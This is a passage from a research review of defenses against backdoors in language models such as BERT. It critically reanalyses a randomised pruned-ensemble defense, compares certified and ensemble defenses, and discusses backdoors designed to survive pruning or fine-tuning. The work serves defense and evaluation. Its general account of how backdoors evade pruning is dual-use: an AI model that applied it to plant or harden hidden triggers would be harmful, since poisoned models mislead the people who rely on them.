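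Fine-tuning removes much more of these backdoors than of the rare-string ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the LFR was 41.73% for HiddenKiller and 35.37% for StyleBkd, compared with 100% for BadNets under the same conditions. One likely reason is that ordinary reviews contain subordinate clauses and unusual phrasing, so clean data can correct more of what the model learned about these triggers.

### Six ways to choose the heads

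The six strategies differ mainly in how they choose which heads to remove:

- **Gradient-based pruning** removes the heads that matter least for errors on clean data. For each head *h*, it adds up ‖∂*L*/∂*K*ₕ‖ over batches of training examples, where *L* is the error and *K*ₕ is one of the sets of weights that determine where the head attends. It removes the heads with the lowest totals until validation accuracy falls below 85%, then prunes the original download and fine-tunes it.
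- **Gradient-based pruning with sparsification** adds a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning.
- **Layer-wise pruning** removes the heads with the most even attention in each layer, from 20% of them in the early layers to 80% in the deepest. It assumes that backdoors affect the deeper layers more.
- **Reinforcement-learning pruning** removes heads step by step. With probability *ε* it picks a random head, and otherwise it picks the remaining head with the lowest attention variance.
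- **Bayesian pruning** runs the model several times with random neurons switched off and removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty.
- **The randomised ensemble** removes heads at random to build several pruned models.

Chapagain and colleagues describe no reward for the reinforcement-learning strategy to learn from, so as described it is PURE's pruning step with some random choices added. Its LFR was 35.54% on HiddenKiller and 28.11% on StyleBkd, close to the 35.56% and 27.43% that Zhao and colleagues had measured for pruning alone. If this reading of the method is right, adding randomness to a single pruned network made almost no difference.

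### The results

Chapagain and colleagues compared their strategies with PURE and three kinds of fine-tuning. One of these uses a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002. Another, maximum-entropy fine-tuning, first trains the model to be uncertain about everything, in the hope of breaking the link between trigger and target class, and then fine-tunes it normally. All figures are percentages:

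| Method | HiddenKiller: clean accuracy | HiddenKiller: LFR | StyleBkd: clean accuracy | StyleBkd: LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 91.94 | 41.73 ± 3.97 | 92.26 | 35.37 ± 2.05 |
| Higher learning rate | 91.53 | 33.35 ± 3.86 | 91.29 | 28.22 ± 3.82 |
| Maximum entropy | 91.42 | 49.16 ± 3.10 | 91.69 | 29.77 ± 5.59 |
| PURE | 91.55 | 34.53 ± 0.91 | 91.67 | 29.53 ± 2.16 |
| Gradient-based | 91.61 | **31.71 ± 0.85** | 91.32 | 30.29 ± 1.36 |
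| Gradient-based, sparsified | 92.69 | 33.62 ± 1.90 | 90.96 | 31.56 ± 2.85 |
| Layer-wise | 92.55 | 37.35 ± 0.78 | 92.53 | 33.01 ± 2.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.70 | 35.54 ± 1.99 | 92.83 | **28.11 ± 1.52** |
| Bayesian | 92.61 | 37.37 ± 1.37 | 92.59 | 29.52 ± 1.25 |
| Randomised ensemble | 92.42 | 37.54 ± 2.50 | 92.60 | 32.31 ± 4.34 |

The randomised ensemble lowered the LFR by 4.2 percentage points on HiddenKiller and 3.1 on StyleBkd, compared with fine-tuning alone. Of the six pruning strategies, it was the second weakest on StyleBkd and the weakest on HiddenKiller, where layer-wise and Bayesian pruning did almost no better.

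The ensemble's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's. Bayesian pruning did equally well with a single network, so the gain may not come from voting, even though ensembles often improve accuracy.

The comparison with a higher learning rate is the least favourable to the ensemble. Raising the learning rate requires no pruning and only one model, yet its LFR was about four points lower than the ensemble's on both attacks. Its clean accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On StyleBkd, it also performed about as well as the best pruning strategy. However, Zhao and colleagues found it unreliable against the rare-string attacks. When the attacker had the user's dataset, BadNets still had an LFR of 99% despite the higher learning rate.

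The 85% accuracy limit may also make the threshold-based strategies look better than they would be in practice. Chapagain and colleagues call this limit optimal because, for gradient-based pruning, lowering it from 95% reduced the LFR without much loss of accuracy. A real defender would not have the trigger, so they could not measure the LFR or choose the limit this way.

### Errors that a clean model would also make

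The LFR of 37.54% can include ordinary errors as well as backdoor successes, because even a model with no backdoor misclassifies some of the rewritten negative reviews. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a clean BERT on clean SST-2 data and measured a flip rate of 25.47% for the syntactic trigger and 17.80% for the style trigger.

The backdoor's own contribution is what lies above this level. The share of it that a defense removes is

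(LFR after fine-tuning only − LFR with the defense) ÷ (LFR after fine-tuning only − clean-model flip rate)

For the randomised ensemble on HiddenKiller, this is (41.73 − 37.54) ÷ (41.73 − 25.47), or about 26%. Neither group of researchers published this calculation, which combines figures from both papers:

| Method | Excess removed, HiddenKiller | Excess removed, StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised ensemble | 26% | 17% |
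| Layer-wise | 27% | 13% |
| Bayesian | 27% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 41% |
| Gradient-based | 62% | 29% |
| PURE | 44% | 33% |
| Higher learning rate | 52% | 41% |

The correction improves the results of every successful defense because it excludes errors that no backdoor defense could be expected to fix, but it doesn't change the defenses' ranking. The ensemble left in place about three-quarters of the excess on HiddenKiller and more than four-fifths on StyleBkd.

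Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* that researchers should always subtract the clean model's rate. They give two reasons why a clean model fails on rewritten texts. The rewriting may produce text unlike anything in the training data, which they found for 21.1% of a test set rewritten as poetry. It may also change the sentiment, so that the supposedly wrong answer is correct.

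Their clean BERT gave the attacker's answer on 25.46% of the syntactic texts, almost exactly the figure used above. But for Bible-style texts they measured 79.98%, while Zhao and colleagues measured 17.80%. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, so the two groups must have rewritten the texts or counted successes differently. The 17.80% figure is the right one to use here because it comes from the same experiments as the 35.37% for the backdoored model. Still, the correction for StyleBkd is less reliable than the one for HiddenKiller.

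Pruning with PURE may also cause much of the error that looks like a surviving backdoor. When Zhao and colleagues applied PURE to a clean BERT, its label flip rate (LFR) rose to 30.28% for the syntactic trigger and 23.22% for the style trigger. After PURE, the backdoored model's LFR on HiddenKiller, which uses the syntactic trigger, was 34.53%, only about four points higher than the clean model's.

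The same could be true of the randomised ensemble, but Chapagain and colleagues do not report testing it on a clean model. If random pruning did as much damage as PURE, the ensemble would have removed about 55% of the backdoor's own effect on HiddenKiller and 48% on StyleBkd. That would be a more encouraging result for random pruning's effect on backdoors, but the user would still get the same number of wrong answers.

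### How reliable the difference is

The ensemble's improvement over plain fine-tuning is small compared with the variation between runs. On HiddenKiller, one standard deviation around the mean spans 35.0% to 40.0% for the ensemble and 37.8% to 45.7% for fine-tuning only. The ranges overlap even more on StyleBkd.

Chapagain and colleagues do not state how many runs they averaged. If it was five for every method, as in PURE's rare-string tests, the ensemble's improvement is 2.0 standard errors on HiddenKiller and 1.4 on StyleBkd, and neither would pass the usual test for statistical significance. The evidence for the best strategies is stronger. Gradient-based pruning improved on fine-tuning by 5.5 standard errors on HiddenKiller, and reinforcement-learning pruning by 6.4 on StyleBkd, although picking the best of six strategies after seeing the results exaggerates both figures.

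The methods also may not have been compared under the same conditions. The figures for PURE and the three kinds of fine-tuning match those Zhao and colleagues published to the second decimal place, except for a spread of 3.86 where the earlier paper has 1.86, which looks like a copying error. Chapagain and colleagues therefore probably reused the old baselines instead of running them again. Small differences in software or in the poisoned starting model could then account for some of the gap of three or four points.

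The two papers also describe the data split differently. Zhao and colleagues used 6,730 examples for validation and 872 for testing, while Chapagain and colleagues report the reverse. If both descriptions are accurate, the new strategies and the old baselines were tested on different texts. Chapagain and colleagues may have made a mistake, since they cite Zhao and colleagues' paper for the split. With 872 test examples, about half of them negative, the ensemble's advantage is roughly 18 reviews on HiddenKiller and 13 on StyleBkd.

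### What the vote contributed

Chapagain and colleagues do not compare the ensemble with a single randomly pruned model, so their results cannot show whether voting helped. Random pruning alone might have produced the whole improvement. Voting might even have weakened the defense, if single pruned models had a lower LFR than the ensemble.

A rough calculation suggests that voting lowered the LFR much less than it would have with independent members. After fine-tuning only, the HiddenKiller backdoor raised the LFR by 16.26 points above the clean-model rate, so it worked on about 22% of the negative reviews that a clean model would classify correctly. If pruning had no effect and the backdoor had an independent 22% chance of working on each member for each of these reviews, a majority vote of three members would lower the LFR from 41.73% to about 35%, and a vote of eleven to about 27%. The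 actual ensemble lowered it only to 37.54%. For three members on StyleBkd, the same calculation gives about 27%, compared with the actual 32.31%.

The most likely explanation is that the survival rate differs greatly between reviews, in which case voting changes little. Alternatively, pruning may have made the members worse at classifying rewritten sentences in general, as PURE did with a clean model. The members would then also be wrong on many of the same reviews, since the same rewrites are difficult for all of them.

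On both attacks, the ensemble's LFR varied more between runs than that of the other five pruning strategies. If the random choice of heads were the main source of this variation, combining many members should average it out and give steadier results than a single network. The ensemble may have had very few members, or the variation may come from something all members share, such as the poisoned model they start from.

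### Could voting help when pruning is unstable?

Voting might be more useful against rare strings, where the results of pruning alone vary widely between runs. The LFR against BadNets averages 34.91%, but the individual runs were very different. Zhao and colleagues do not give the individual results, but two runs at about 73% and three at about 9.5% would produce this mean and standard deviation, as would one run at 97% and four at 19%.

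If a defender could combine five such outcomes in one ensemble, the three good members in the first case would usually outvote the two bad ones, and the ensemble's LFR would be between 10% and 15%, depending on how much the good members' mistakes overlap. In the second case, the LFR would be between 16% and 19%. Both are much lower than the 35% expected from a single pruned model.

Voting can raise the LFR when most members fail. With backdoors planted using Yelp reviews, pruning alone had an average LFR of 52.94% with a standard deviation of 41.89 points. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 7% would fit these figures. If the members erred independently, a vote of all five would then raise the LFR to about 63%. But two runs at 99% and three at 22% would also fit, and a vote would then leave the rate unchanged or reduce it.

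This remains a hypothesis, because PURE's runs differ in their random seeds, not in randomly chosen masks. Whether an ensemble would help also depends on where the variation comes from. If pruning and fine-tuning the same poisoned model sometimes removes the backdoor and sometimes leaves it, a defender can produce both kinds of model and have them vote. But if the results vary because some poisoned models are harder to clean than others, the ensemble's members will tend to succeed or fail together, since the defender has only one poisoned model.

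Chapagain and colleagues did not test the ensemble on attacks where outvoting unlucky pruning runs could have helped. Pruning alone was already quite stable against HiddenKiller and StyleBkd in the earlier experiments, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 2.41 points, so there were few such runs to outvote. A test against rare-string triggers would be more informative, and would also show how the ensemble compares with PURE's attention penalty, which already brings BadNets and RIPPLe close to the clean-model rate with a single network.

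### Replications and larger models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the randomised ensemble or a test of it on a model that generates text. Other researchers have repeated the experiments with PURE. Jin and colleagues found that PURE reduced HiddenKiller's success rate on BERT from 94.16% to 35.26%, close to the 34.53% reported in the original PURE paper.

Jin and colleagues also tried PURE on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, where it was less effective. On the same sentiment task, PURE reduced HiddenKiller's success rate from 83.27% to 40.24%. BadNets succeeded 33.45% of the time after PURE on Llama 2, compared with 16.98% on BERT. Both models acted as classifiers in these tests. For backdoors that affect generated text, such as making a model refuse harmless requests, Jin and colleagues compared other defenses but did not include PURE. The Llama 2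 results give some reason to doubt that head pruning works as well on larger models, but they come from targeted pruning of one network.

After the ensemble study, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi took a different approach in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), training a model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. They test this on models including BERT and three language models with about 7 billion parameters, and mention their pruning study only as related work. The new method requires poisoned examples, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger and can't reconstruct it still needs something like pruning.

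Their new paper also points out that some defenses redirect a trigger to a different class instead of disabling it, which a measure that tracks only the original target class will miss. The LFR has this problem because it counts only negative reviews that become positive. If the trigger turned positive reviews negative after pruning, the LFR would look excellent. Chapagain and colleagues did not report accuracy on triggered positive reviews in their 2025 study, so this remains possible for all six strategies.

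Such gaps are common in the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that researchers rarely test a defense against attackers who know it, and often say too little about how it affects a model without a backdoor. About 80% of the papers came with source code. Chapagain and colleagues also link to a code repository, which may make their experiment easier to repeat.

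A more complete test would take little computing time. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model in about 17 minutes on a consumer graphics card, so fine-tuning eleven randomly pruned members would take a little over three hours. Recording each member's LFR separately from the combined vote's would show how much of the improvement comes from pruning and how much from voting.

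## Other ensemble defenses tested on language models

On BERT, removing different attention heads from each ensemble member does not seem to have made the members different enough for voting to help much. Other ensemble defenses vary the words that each member reads, add random noise to weights and inputs, give the models different roles in training, or use models from different sources. Their published figures come from different attacks and starting points, so they do not show which would beat random pruning.

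### Different words for each member

DPA gives each member different training examples. TextGuard instead gives each member different words from every example. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, designed it for developers who train a text classifier on untrusted data. It has five steps:

1. Choose a number of groups, *m*.
2. Use a hash to assign each word to a group, as DPA does with training examples. The same word goes to the same group in every text.
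3. Sort the words in each group into a fixed order, such as their order in BERT's vocabulary.
4. Give each shortened text the label of the full text, and train one classifier per group.
5. Split each new input in the same way, let each classifier label its own part, and take a majority vote.

With three groups, the poisoned review "good and cf solid storytelling" might be split into "cf storytelling", "solid", and "and good". Only one member ever receives "cf", so the backdoor can control at most one of the three votes. Sorting the words also destroys the sentence structure, so an attacker cannot use word order as a trigger.

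The certificate has the same form as DPA's. With *A* votes for the winning class, *B* for a rival and the same tie-break term *t*, the trigger cannot change the prediction as long as

number of different trigger words ≤ (*A* − *B* − *t*) ÷ 2

The proof is also the same, with trigger words in place of training examples, because each word reaches only one member. If seven members vote six to one, a trigger of one or two words cannot change the prediction.

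The number of poisoned examples does not appear in this formula, which is a large advantage over DPA. HSOL, a dataset of texts labelled toxic or normal, has 5,823 training examples. Poisoning 1% of them means poisoning 58, so DPA would need at least 116 members, each trained on very little data. Pei and colleagues compared the two methods against one-word triggers with 1% of the data poisoned. The table gives the share of test texts that each method classified correctly with a certificate:

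| Dataset | TextGuard | DPA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 39.0% | 0% |
| HSOL (toxic or normal) | 62.3% | 12.4% |
| AG's News (four news topics) | 75.9% | 0% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, TextGuard's figures fell by less than three points, while DPA could certify nothing on any of the datasets.

TextGuard's guarantee does not cover wrong labels. If the attacker also relabels the poisoned examples, TextGuard guarantees only that its answer will match that of an ensemble trained on the same wrong labels without the trigger. The wrong labels themselves lower accuracy. On HSOL with seven groups, certified accuracy against a one-word trigger fell from 56% to 22% as the poisoned share rose from 10% to 30%.

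Splitting texts also makes the members less accurate. With seven groups and correct labels, the ensemble classified 82.9% of HSOL texts correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier. It could certify 64.2% against one trigger word, 40.0% against two and 15.3% against three. SST-2 sentences average 19 words. With nine groups, each member sees about two words of a sentence, so "not" and "bad" may go to different members.

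Pei and colleagues therefore also built a more practical version that gives up the guarantee. Every member reads the whole test text, and only words that look like possible triggers are split between the groups during training. On SST-2 with 10% of the data poisoned, this version reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 15.7% for rare words, from 100% to 19.1% for an inserted sentence, and from 89.1% to 35.4% for HiddenKiller. Clean accuracy fell by one to two points. The randomly pruned ensemble had a similar final rate for HiddenKiller, 37.54%, but the rate before pruning was only about 42%.

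On HSOL, the success rate of the inserted sentence rose from 10% when the members read whole test texts to 78% when they read split ones. The sentence, "I watch this 3D movie", has five different words, and an ensemble of seven can certify against at most three.

Pei and colleagues leave poisoned pretrained weights to future work. The version with the guarantee should still limit the effect of a trigger such as "cf", because only one member would receive it, even if every member would respond to it. The practical version offers no such protection, since every member receives the trigger.

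### Random edits and random noise

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, consider the same situation as random pruning, in which a user downloads a poisoned model and has clean data to fine-tune it. Their method, FRS, varies both the members' weights and the text they read:

1. Fine-tune the model once on clean data, adding a little random noise to the ten layers nearest the output after every training step.
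2. Make 20 copies, add different noise to the same layers of each, and keep these copies for all queries.
3. For each new input, search for the words whose alteration changes the model's output most.
4. Give each copy its own randomly edited version of the input, with most of the edits around those words.
5. Take a majority vote.

Step 2 resembles drawing fixed random masks, except that it changes the weights slightly instead of deleting heads. The edits in step 4 can remove "cf" from the review, which keeps the backdoor from being triggered even in a copy that still has it.

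FRS certifies, at a chosen confidence level, that the ensemble gives an edited text the same label that a clean model would give the original. This holds as long as the trigger is short enough. For a fully trained model, the condition is

*p* − (1 − *ωⁿ*) > 0.5

where *p* is a lower bound, estimated from the votes, on the probability that a random copy gives the winning answer. The trigger has *n* words, and *ω* is the probability that step 4 edits any one of them, so *ωⁿ* is the probability that it edits them all. If all 20 copies agree, *p* is 0.86 at 95% confidence, and *ωⁿ* must be greater than 0.64. With *ω* = 0.9, the certificate covers triggers of up to four words. With *ω* = 0.5, it does not cover even one.

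This guarantee is weaker than TextGuard's because it rests on two assumptions that a defender cannot easily check. He and colleagues assume that the noisy ensemble answers ordinary text as a clean model would. They also take *ω* from the part of the text that step 3 flagged, so the calculation assumes that the search found the trigger.

A certificate against changed words can also be undesirable, because changing one word may change a text's meaning. In one test, He and colleagues used "not" as a trigger. FRS labelled "The movie is not worth watching" positive, which they counted as a successful defense because the sentence without "not" was positive. For an ordinary user, that label is wrong. TextGuard's certificate has the same problem, because a prediction that no one-word trigger can change also stays the same when "not" is inserted.

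He and colleagues tested FRS on SST-2 against RIPPLe, LWP and BadPre, an attack that poisons the pretrained model without using any data from the user's task. They also repeated the tests without step 2, so that all copies had the same weights. The table gives the results for BERT-base:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR with FRS | ASR without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLe | 82.36% | 45.12% | 46.85% |
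| LWP | 85.67% | 34.25% | 36.18% |
| BadPre | 91.64% | 18.64% | 20.29% |

The last column is the most relevant to random pruning. Giving each copy different weights lowered the attack success rate by less than two points. Leaving out the noise during fine-tuning, which all copies share, raised the rate by four to seven points. This suggests that small random differences between copies of one poisoned model do little to improve a vote, although removing half the heads is a much larger change than this noise.

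Adding copies also soon stopped helping. Against BadPre, going from 10 copies to 20 lowered the rate from 22.1% to 18.6%, but 80 copies did no better than 40. One would expect this if the backdoor survives much more often on some inputs than on others.

The success rates are hard to interpret. If the test set contained only triggered negative reviews, each one would get either the correct label or the attacker's, so the two shares would add up to 100%. For FRS against RIPPLe, they add up to 118%. The test set apparently included some positive reviews, so these rates are not comparable with the LFRs in the pruning experiments.

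Attacks also succeeded less often against FRS than against TextGuard, where RIPPLe's success rate was 52.62%. But He and colleagues gave both methods 20 members, while Pei and colleagues never used more than nine groups. Splitting an average SST-2 sentence among 20 members leaves about one word for each. On the 8-billion-parameter language model LLaMA3-8B, the gap shrank to about three points, with attack success rates of 26.82% against FRS and 29.95% against TextGuard.

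### A partner that absorbs the backdoor

An ensemble can also be used during training and then discarded. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, observe that a backdoor is a very simple rule. A small network can learn that the trigger word "cf" means "positive" more easily than it can learn to judge reviews in general. Their method, Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), trains a small model together with the main one, so that the small model learns the backdoor instead of the main model.

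The small model consists of the first few layers of the same kind of network. During training, DPoE combines the two models' outputs as

combined = softmax(log *p* + *β* · log *b*)

where *p* and *b* are the probabilities from the main and the small model, and *β* sets the small model's influence. With *β* = 1, this means multiplying the two probabilities for each class and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Training reduces the error of the combined output, but only the main model classifies new inputs.

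Suppose the training data contains a negative review with the trigger "cf" and the label "positive". The main model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, and the small model, which has already learned the trigger, gives it 0.99. The combined probability is 0.99. Training corrects the main model's score for a class in proportion to the remaining error, which is 0.01 here but would be 0.5 if the main model were alone, so the poisoned review has a fiftieth of its normal effect. If the small model gives each label a probability of 0.5 for an ordinary review, the combined output equals the main model's own, and the main model learns from that review as usual.

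The attacker's wrong labels can still reduce accuracy, so DPoE adds one of several techniques for learning from unreliable labels. One of these, R-Drop, runs every training example through the main model twice, with different random neurons switched off each time, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. R-Drop resembles random pruning, but it makes the finished model more consistent instead of producing ensemble members that vote.

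With R-Drop, DPoE achieved these attack success rates on SST-2 with BERT:

| Trigger | No defense | DPoE | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 97.8% | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.8% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Sentence structure (HiddenKiller) | 95.8% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Mixture of all three | 96.8% | 12.7% | 20.6% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 89% and 92%. On Llama-2-7B, the rates for the same four attacks were between 7% and 20%.

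DPoE did better than the clean model in every row, but this is not necessarily good. The main model may have learned to avoid the target class whenever the trigger appears, which the attack success rate does not measure.

DPoE needs no clean data. To choose settings such as *β*, it treats training examples as probably poisoned if the small model is very confident on them and the main model is not. But it can only deal with backdoors in the training data. If the backdoor is already in a downloaded model and the user fine-tunes on clean data, the small model has no poisoned examples from which to learn the trigger.

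A single small model may also fail to learn several kinds of trigger at once. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, replace it with four, and a further small network decides how much weight each gets for a given input. The second term in the formula above becomes

*β* · Σⱼ *g*ⱼ · log *b*ⱼ

where *b*ⱼ comes from small model *j* and the weights *g*ⱼ add up to 1. Before the main training, the defender takes a small clean dataset, adds triggers of a different type for each small model, and trains the model to recognise them. The defender must therefore guess what types of trigger an attacker might use, though not the trigger itself.

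This nested version usually did better than DPoE against mixed triggers, but the results varied a lot. Graf and colleagues tested both defenses against a mix of rare words, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. On TREC, a set of questions in six categories, the attack success rate was 10.8% with the nested version and 85.2% with DPoE. On SST-2, the rates were 44.7% and 53.7%, both far above the clean model's 16.8%.

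It is also unclear how well DPoE works. When Graf and colleagues reran it on SST-2 with the sentence-structure trigger, the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% in the original study, although two of the three researchers had worked on both. Results for the nested version were also unpredictable. Removing the preliminary training lowered this trigger's success rate from 40.0% to 12.9% on SST-2 but raised it from 4.2% to 99.8% on TREC. Graf and colleagues name the large number of settings as their method's main limitation. A defender who does not know the trigger may have no reliable way to tell whether the defense has worked.

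### Parts from different models

A user can often find several models for the same task. If different attackers poisoned them, or one attacker poisoned them in different ways, their backdoors probably differ. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) report that averaging the models' weights dilutes each backdoor but usually takes three to six models of the same kind. They propose building one network from parts of two or more models instead, in the hope that this interrupts every backdoor.

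The method builds a model from the weights of several source models, none of which has to be clean. In each layer of a transformer, it chooses a source for each of six sets of weights, four in the attention part and two in the feed-forward part. A program searches for a pattern in which connected parts rarely come from the same source. The pattern depends only on the architecture, so the defender can reuse it for other models with the same architecture. The defender then builds several candidates and picks one using 20 to 50 clean examples per class.

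Li and colleagues justify switching with a simplified network of two layers. Suppose attackers have altered two copies of this network in different ways. For a given input, let *a* be the difference in output caused by their different changes to the first layer, and *b* the difference caused by their different changes to the second. The averaged model lies halfway between the two, so its distances from them add up to |*a* + *b*|. A switched model takes one layer from each, and its distances add up to |*a*| + |*b*|. Because

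|*a* + *b*| ≤ |*a*| + |*b*|

the switched model is at least as far from the two backdoored models in total. The proof covers networks without nonlinear steps and ignores a small term, but simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results.

This argument is fairly weak for real models. A greater distance from the backdoored models does not prove that the trigger stops working, and the backdoor may affect a deep network's output by many routes. The evidence for the defense therefore has to come from experiments. Li and colleagues report that the defense protected better than weight averaging when few models were available.

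If the sources share a backdoor, the result depends on how similar their weights are. If the attacker changed two models in exactly the same way, *a* and *b* are both zero, and switching or averaging reproduces the backdoored model. This could easily happen if both models descend from the same poisoned download. When only some of the sources share a backdoor, averaging gives the shared backdoor more weight than the others. Li and colleagues report that switching remains effective in this case, presumably because parts from the other sources can still interrupt the backdoor.

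For the same reason, the method is of little use to someone with only one suspect model. Copies of that model have the same weights except where they have been pruned or fine-tuned differently, so swapping parts between them would change very little.

### Different subnetworks

The defense most similar to random pruning is probably Lockdown (NeurIPS 2023), which is meant for federated learning. In that setting, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, so any of them could poison the model. Each participant trains only a sparse subnetwork of the shared model. A consensus rule then removes parameters that appear in too few participants' subnetworks, on the assumption that these are more likely to carry a backdoor.

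Lockdown separates the participants while the network is learning the backdoor, so a malicious participant's changes tend to stay in a limited part of the network. Random pruning, by contrast, starts after the backdoor has spread through the weights. Lockdown's published tests used image classifiers, so they do not show how well the idea works on language.

### Voting on free text

All the defenses above were tested mainly on classifiers, where members that agree give exactly the same label. Models that write text rarely produce the same answer twice. Three good summaries of an article will differ in wording, so a simple vote would count each as a different answer.

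Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways to combine such models. A system can choose one model before generating any text, combine the models' predictions for each next word, or let every model finish and then choose an answer. Choosing a model in advance gives no protection if that model has the backdoor.

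An ensemble that averages its members' predictions word by word can produce the attacker's text even when only a minority of members have the backdoor. Suppose one of three models has the backdoor and gives the attacker's first word a probability of 1.0. The other two agree on the best ordinary word but give it only 0.4 each, because there are many sensible ways to begin. The attacker's word averages 0.33 and the ordinary word 0.27, so the ensemble chooses the attacker's word. The problem can get worse later in the answer, because the clean models have to continue from the attacker's first word.

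Choosing between finished answers avoids this, but the system needs a way to judge which answers agree or which is best. This is relatively easy if the backdoor produces nonsense, but much harder if the attacker changes one file path in an otherwise normal command, because the answers may look almost the same.

Fu and colleagues provide some evidence that ensembles can suppress backdoors in generated text, though they were studying model fingerprints. These are harmless backdoors that some companies plant in their models so that a secret question produces a fixed answer that proves ownership. They combined three models with separate fingerprints and found that the ensemble rarely gave the secret answers if it favoured output that the other models also scored as plausible. Simply averaging the models' next-word probabilities suppressed the answers much less reliably, which is consistent with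 the example above. Fingerprints whose answers resembled normal text were also harder to suppress when the ensemble chose between finished answers.

These conditions favoured the ensemble because each fingerprint was present in only one of the three models. Randomly pruned copies of one poisoned model would not have this advantage.

### How the defenses compare

The table lists the defenses tested on language models, with random head pruning for comparison:

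| Defense | What differs between members | What the defender assumes is clean | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random head pruning | the heads removed | fine-tuning data | none |
| TextGuard, certified version | the words each member reads | pretrained weights; wrong labels still do harm | yes, for triggers with few different words |
| TextGuard, practical version | the suspicious words each member sees in training | pretrained weights | none |
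| FRS | noise in the weights and edits to the input | fine-tuning data | yes, if two further assumptions hold |
| DPoE | the models' size and role in training | pretrained weights | none |
| Nested DPoE | the type of trigger each small model learns | pretrained weights and a small dataset | none |
| Module switching | the source of each part of one combined network | a small validation set; the sources must not all share the same backdoor | none for deep networks |
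| Ensembles of text generators | the models' origin and training | no model has to be clean, but most must not share the trigger | none |

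## Backdoors designed to survive pruning or be switched on by it

Defenses often look better when tested against attackers who do not expect them. Chapagain and colleagues tested their randomised ensemble only on two attacks, both designed to hide the trigger rather than to withstand pruning. An attacker who expects pruning could try to make the backdoor survive it, or could release a model that behaves well until somebody prunes it. Nobody appears to have tried either approach against a randomly pruned ensemble of language models, but several studies test the assumptions behind this defense.

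### Clean and malicious behaviour in the same neurons

Pruning can remove a backdoor with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs only if the backdoor uses components that the network does not need to process those inputs. Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can prevent this separation. They built versions of their face, speech and traffic-sign networks in which triggered and ordinary inputs activated the same neurons. In the face-recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed inactive on both kinds of input.

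Removing the least active neurons first no longer worked. For face recognition, accuracy on ordinary images had fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. For speech recognition, cutting the success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original backdoor. Without any defense, the new backdoor was only slightly weaker than the original. Its success rate was about the same for faces and speech, and fell from 99% to 90% for traffic signs.

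Fine-tuning after pruning rescued the defense in two of the three systems and helped in the third. The table gives attack success rates:

| Network | Backdoor | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
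| Traffic signs | original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning works here because ordinary inputs activate the backdoor's neurons, so training on clean data changes them. For traffic signs, hiding the backdoor from pruning made it much more vulnerable to fine-tuning alone. The remaining 36.6% success rate is also less serious than it seems, because any wrong answer counted as a success for that attack.

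A random mask removes neurons regardless of how active they are, so the inactive neurons could not serve as decoys. But it could not separate the backdoor from the ordinary behaviour, because removing a neuron they share harms both. A random ensemble would have to rely on fine-tuning to restore the ordinary behaviour without restoring the backdoor. All three networks were convolutional, so this may not carry over to transformers.

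### A backdoor in every layer

Layerwise weight poisoning (LWP) is closer to the BERT setting. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* introduced it to counter fine-tuning, not head pruning, because users could erase earlier backdoors by changing their fine-tuning settings. LWP appeared three years before PURE.

Zhao and colleagues measured the following label flip rates after applying PURE, depending on which dataset the attacker had used. The user always fine-tuned on SST-2:

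| Model | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.57% | 16.87% | 71.07% |
| RoBERTa | 18.73% | 15.28% | 57.80% |
| DistilBERT | 18.64% | 36.16% | 76.21% |

An attacker without the user's dataset did much worse against all three models. Keeping the data private therefore gives some protection, but many people fine-tune on public datasets. One of the low figures is also less attributable to PURE, since LWP with IMDB data reached only 18.13% on RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning.

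On SST-2, pruning without PURE's attention penalty left the BERT backdoor almost intact. If randomly pruned ensemble members behaved similarly, voting would make the attack even more reliable. Removing different heads might give a different result, but a backdoor planted throughout the network may not depend on any particular head.

More severe pruning is not an easy solution. Zhao and colleagues note that a lower accuracy limit can allow 95% of BERT's heads to be removed, but that this worsens the model's ordinary performance.

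*Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) also reports a transformer backdoor that withstood the defenses tested against it, and suggests that redundancy limits the effect of pruning single neurons. This argument applies less directly to a random ensemble that removes whole heads, because that is a larger change.

### Backdoors that tolerate changed weights

Fine-tuning saved the pruning defense in the 2018 experiments, but Liu and colleagues could not guarantee that it always would. They warned that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to another good solution that still contains the backdoor.

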